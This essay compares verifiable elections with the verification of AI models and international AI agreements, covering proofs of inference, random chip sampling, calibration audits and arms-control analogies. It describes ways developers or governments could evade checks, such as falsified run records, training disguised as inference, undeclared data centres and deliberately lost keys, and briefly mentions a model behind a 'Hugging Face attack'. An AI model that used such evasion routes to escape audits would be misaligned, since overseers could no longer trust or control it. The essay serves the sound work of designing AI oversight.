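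Bernhard and colleagues say that a voting system has dispute resolution if a third party can correctly decide who is right. To settle a dispute over an AI proof, the third party would probably have to inspect the weights and run the model herself. That would bring back the trusted intermediary the proof was supposed to replace.

The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens when a check fails, as in a risk-limiting audit, where failure to confirm the result leads to a full hand count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has broken the agreement, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Similarly, a failed proof could automatically lead to a supervised re-run. However, while a hand count puts the right winner in office, a re-run would expose a forbidden model only after somebody had trained it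 and perhaps copied it.

Lost keys may cause more trouble in AI than in voting. The cryptographers' association and the canton of Basel-Stadt both wanted to decrypt their votes, but a developer that would rather avoid scrutiny has a reason to lose the random number that opens a commitment, or the saved weights an auditor needs for a re-run. OpenAI may have had good reason to deactivate the main model from the Hugging Face attack before METR could run it. Still, a rule that excuses missing material would invite abuse, while treating every loss as a violation would sometimes punish an honest company for an accident such as the failure of three USB sticks.

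US guidelines allow cryptographic voting systems but offer no procedure for certifying them, and no government has approved a protocol for proofs about AI models. The White House accord leaves standards for later. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. The accord uses "will" only where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

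Finally, proofs of inference may solve a problem that few people are worried about. One of the cybersecurity experts interviewed by Haney and colleagues called end-to-end verifiable voting "a solution in search of a problem". Proofs of inference show which model wrote a reply, but most of the public argument in 2026 has been about whether models are safe and what companies do with the models they don't release.

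An agreement between rival governments would be different, because each would badly want to know whether the other was keeping to it. So far, such governments have agreed on nothing that needs checking. The dialogue and incident channel the United States and China announced in September have no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

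### What a sample can and can't find

Random samples work well in elections because a cheat has to alter many votes to change the winner. A sample of 59 ballots will probably expose a false ten-point win. Sampling also works against any AI fraud that is profitable only when repeated many times. A company that secretly serves a cheaper model saves a fraction of a cent per reply, so it has to swap many replies to profit, and an auditor who tests a few hundred at random will probably notice.

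A single training run can be enough to break an agreement. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 runs and falsifies the record of one. An auditor who checks 59 of the records has about a 6% chance of picking the false one, and she would need to check 950 to have a 95% chance. If the developer never declared the run that broke the agreement, she could check all 1,000 records and find nothing wrong.

Election auditors partly solve this problem with the ballot manifest, which they compile without relying on the scanners. An AI inspector could similarly list chips instead of runs, using manufacturers' sales records and visits to data centres.

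Random checks would then be very likely to detect a training run large enough to matter. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who propose a global pause on training estimate that going significantly beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If the list had ten million chips and a forbidden run used 200,000 of them throughout, 149 surprise checks of randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

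This calculation depends on three things:

- The inspector must be able to tell what a chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a government in control of a data centre might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model.
- The run must stay large. If better algorithms cut the number of chips to 2,000, she would need about 15,000 checks. The same report expects it to become harder to ignore small data centres, because developers can increasingly split one run among several of them.
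- The list must be complete. A chip in a building that nobody has declared or discovered has no chance of selection.

Incomplete lists are the most serious of these problems. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two start-ups that sell checks of this kind. Lucid Computing uses secure areas of AI chips to confirm which model is running, and Amodo Design re-runs parts of a workload, but neither can detect training in a hidden data centre.

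*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that inspectors look for undeclared training runs by matching every publicly available model to a run that special hardware had verified. If every model had a match, they could infer that a large unverified run was unlikely. This inference is reasonable for a company that trains models to sell them, but it fails for models kept inside the company, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

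Auditing a model by sampling its answers has a different limit, which is that it gets harder as the model improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the simplest case, the smallest calibration error that auditors can detect is the cube root of the ratio of the model's error rate to the number of answers they have marked. With 14,000 marked answers, they can detect a calibration error of about 1.5 percentage points in a model that is wrong 5% of the time. If the model is wrong once in a thousand answers, the smallest calibration error they can detect is about 0.4 points, four times the model's error rate.

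The findings of an AI audit also expire, unlike a certified election result. *The Verification Tax* calculates how long an audit lasts by dividing the error that auditors can tolerate by the rate at which calibration drifts. With a tolerance of two points and a drift of half a point a month, an audit lasts four months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore gives each finding a "validity period", after which auditors have to look again.

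### Ten years or twenty-eight?

David Chaum's 1981 paper on untraceable email introduced the shuffling servers that some verifiable elections use. Cryptographic voting with ballot privacy reached a binding government election 28 years later, in Takoma Park. Risk-limiting audits took ten years to go from Philip Stark's first formulation to statewide use in Colorado.

| Milestone | Cryptographic voting | Risk-limiting audits |
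|---|---|---|
| First formulation | 1981 | 2007 |
| First use or test in public elections | 2009 | 2009 or earlier |
| First statewide use at US polling places | None | 2017 |

The usual comparison, 28 years for cryptographic voting and ten for risk-limiting audits, understates how much slower cryptography was, because it compares one small city with a statewide audit. The gap is much wider for the first public trial. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) cites a paper on tests of risk-limiting audits in California in 2009, only two years after Stark first formulated the method.

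However, 1981 is an early date to start counting from, because Chaum had described only a component, and nobody could have run a city election with it. Once designers had complete systems, the first use came quickly. Helios came out in 2008, and a Belgian university used it to hold an election the following March. Cryptographic voting took decades to become usable in public elections, was used in them soon afterwards, and then hardly spread at polling places.

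That pattern is a more useful warning for AI than the 28-year figure. FlashProve can already prove short outputs from a large model, so a first commercial use could come soon, but it would be weak evidence that regular use will follow.

If proofs about language models took as long as risk-limiting audits, starting from zkLLM in 2024, they would be in wide use in 2034. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's capabilities in software development double every seven months, which would mean about 17 doublings in those ten years. Governments that want to check today's developers can't wait that long. But adoption can be faster when a company has a product to sell, as when Apple adopted hardware attestation without any legislature ordering it to.

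### Is arms control a better comparison?

Few writers have compared verifiable voting with AI verification directly, though Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* comes close. It lists vote counting alongside tax audits, credit decisions and airport searches as cases where an algorithm affects people who can't see all of it and have little recourse if they suspect a mistake. These examples support the comparison on the technical problem, but they involve decisions about individuals rather than contests between governments.

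People who write about AI agreements turn more often to nuclear weapons than to voting. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* starts with the early 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

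Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Choosing a risk limit is a similar judgement. A statistician can calculate how many ballots a 5% limit requires, but not whether 5% is low enough.

*Proving the Negative* also raises an objection that the voting literature doesn't really answer. Monitoring that reassures a rival can reveal secrets, and better analysis reveals more of them. Even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Zero-knowledge proofs don't fully prevent this, because a series of true statements, made weekly for three years, is itself informative. An election produces only one total, so the nearest equivalent in voting is Keeler and Smyth's worry that somebody will store encrypted ballots today and read them decades later.

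Rival governments may also have no reason to accept checks. Parties in a democracy have one because they expect to lose sometimes and to run again. If a lead in AI brought a lasting monopoly, as *Proving the Negative* considers possible, the leader would gain little from letting anyone monitor it, and no proof system could change that. Arms control is the better guide to whether governments will agree to checks, while elections are more useful for understanding what happens once people have agreed to a check and have to make it work. *Proving the Negative* similarly limits its own comparison, calling it "methodological, not strategic".

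### Human auditors or cryptography?

The voting history can be read as predicting that people will go on doing the checking. Officials preferred methods they could start quickly with existing staff, and they didn't always ask whether those methods worked. MIT Election Lab (2023) finds almost no research on traditional fixed-percentage audits, and state laws on them don't seem to rest on rigorously defended criteria. Yet these audits are much more common than risk-limiting ones. AI companies and governments could likewise settle for evaluators whose access nobody has shown to be sufficient.

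Both leading AI countries already rely on people to check AI. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public. China's rules don't give an outside evaluator a continuing place inside the laboratory. For international agreements too, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews the readiest options, and expects that cheats could get round the technical ones until research has advanced considerably. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training now would mean shutting down data centres and sending inspectors (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*).

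The other reading starts from internet voting, where officials have no paper from the voter and cryptographic checks have lasted for years. According to *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023), Switzerland and Estonia legally require that voters be able to check their own votes, and Germany has requirements for non-political elections. AI records are entirely digital, so on this reading AI verification should also come to use cryptographic checks.

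A lack of paper isn't enough to produce strong checks. It didn't produce them in France, and in Switzerland the government had to require them. Large AI training runs also leave physical evidence that internet voting doesn't, because they need buildings, electricity and many chips.

The choice between human auditors and technical methods seems to depend on whether anyone may see the secret information. A developer can show its weights to an evaluator it trusts, so human auditors will probably do most of the verification within one country. The United States and China are unlikely to open their best models to each other's inspectors, and an inspector who may only look at the outside of a server can't tell what it is computing. Cryptography or trusted chips would then be useful for checks that people can't do. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) likewise treats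 oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary.

Governments have two other options. They can leave whatever they can't check out of an agreement, as they did with underground nuclear tests in the 1963 test ban treaty. Or they can restrict the hardware instead of checking the computation. A proposal in Mint would halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved models. Inspectors would then mostly have to count machines and watch factories, which is closer to guarding ballot boxes than to verifying a proof.

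### Six conditional predictions

These predictions are inferences from the voting history. None of them comes from a source.

| If... | Then... | By when | The prediction is wrong if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law requires cryptographic evidence | People with inside access remain the main outside check on Anthropic and OpenAI | End of 2028 | Either company's outside safety assessments rest mainly on proofs that anyone can check |
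| Proving a reply still costs over ten times as much as generating it | No leading developer proves every reply from its main model | End of 2028 | One does |
| Investigators find that somebody altered a developer's records | At least one leading developer starts publishing regular commitments to its logs | Two years after the finding | None does |
| The United States and China sign a binding limit on training | The first version relies mainly on inspectors, chip counts and satellites | End of 2030 | It makes zero-knowledge proofs the main evidence |
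| That agreement lets large data centres keep running approved models | Both countries make chip-based or cryptographic checks compulsory | Five years after signing | The data centres still run under human and external monitoring alone |
| A government makes cryptographic evidence compulsory for AI developers | An honest developer fails a check because of a lost key, a lost record or a software fault | Three years after the rule takes effect | No such case has become public |

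The first prediction, mostly that things will stay as they are, is the safest. The prediction about altered records is less certain because it depends on developers responding to embarrassment as the Swiss government did, and they might just invite more evaluators. The prediction about compulsory checks in data centres is the least certain, because hardware limits could make such checks unnecessary, or the two governments could tolerate more doubt than seems likely now.

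### How far one history can go

The slow spread of verifiable voting is a poor guide to how fast AI developers will adopt verification, though it may still be a fair guide to the obstacles. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where thousands of local offices run elections with little money and their own rules, so advocates of a new method have to persuade them county by county. By contrast, a handful of rich companies train the most capable AI models, so two or three decisions could change practice for most of those models within months.

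The lasting uses of verifiable voting are also too few to show that a lack of paper leads to cryptography.

The people who choose the checks also have different motives in AI. Most election officials have no stake in a wrong result and want the public to trust the right one, but an AI developer can gain from hiding a dangerous model or an embarrassing test. Officials rejected cryptography mainly because it was extra work, whereas developers might reject it because it would expose what they want to hide. Voluntary adoption may therefore be even less likely in AI than it was in elections, and a legal requirement more important.

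A crisis could change all these dates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Congress also moved quickly after the disputed 2000 election, passing the Help America Vote Act within two years. The act brought many paperless machines into polling places.
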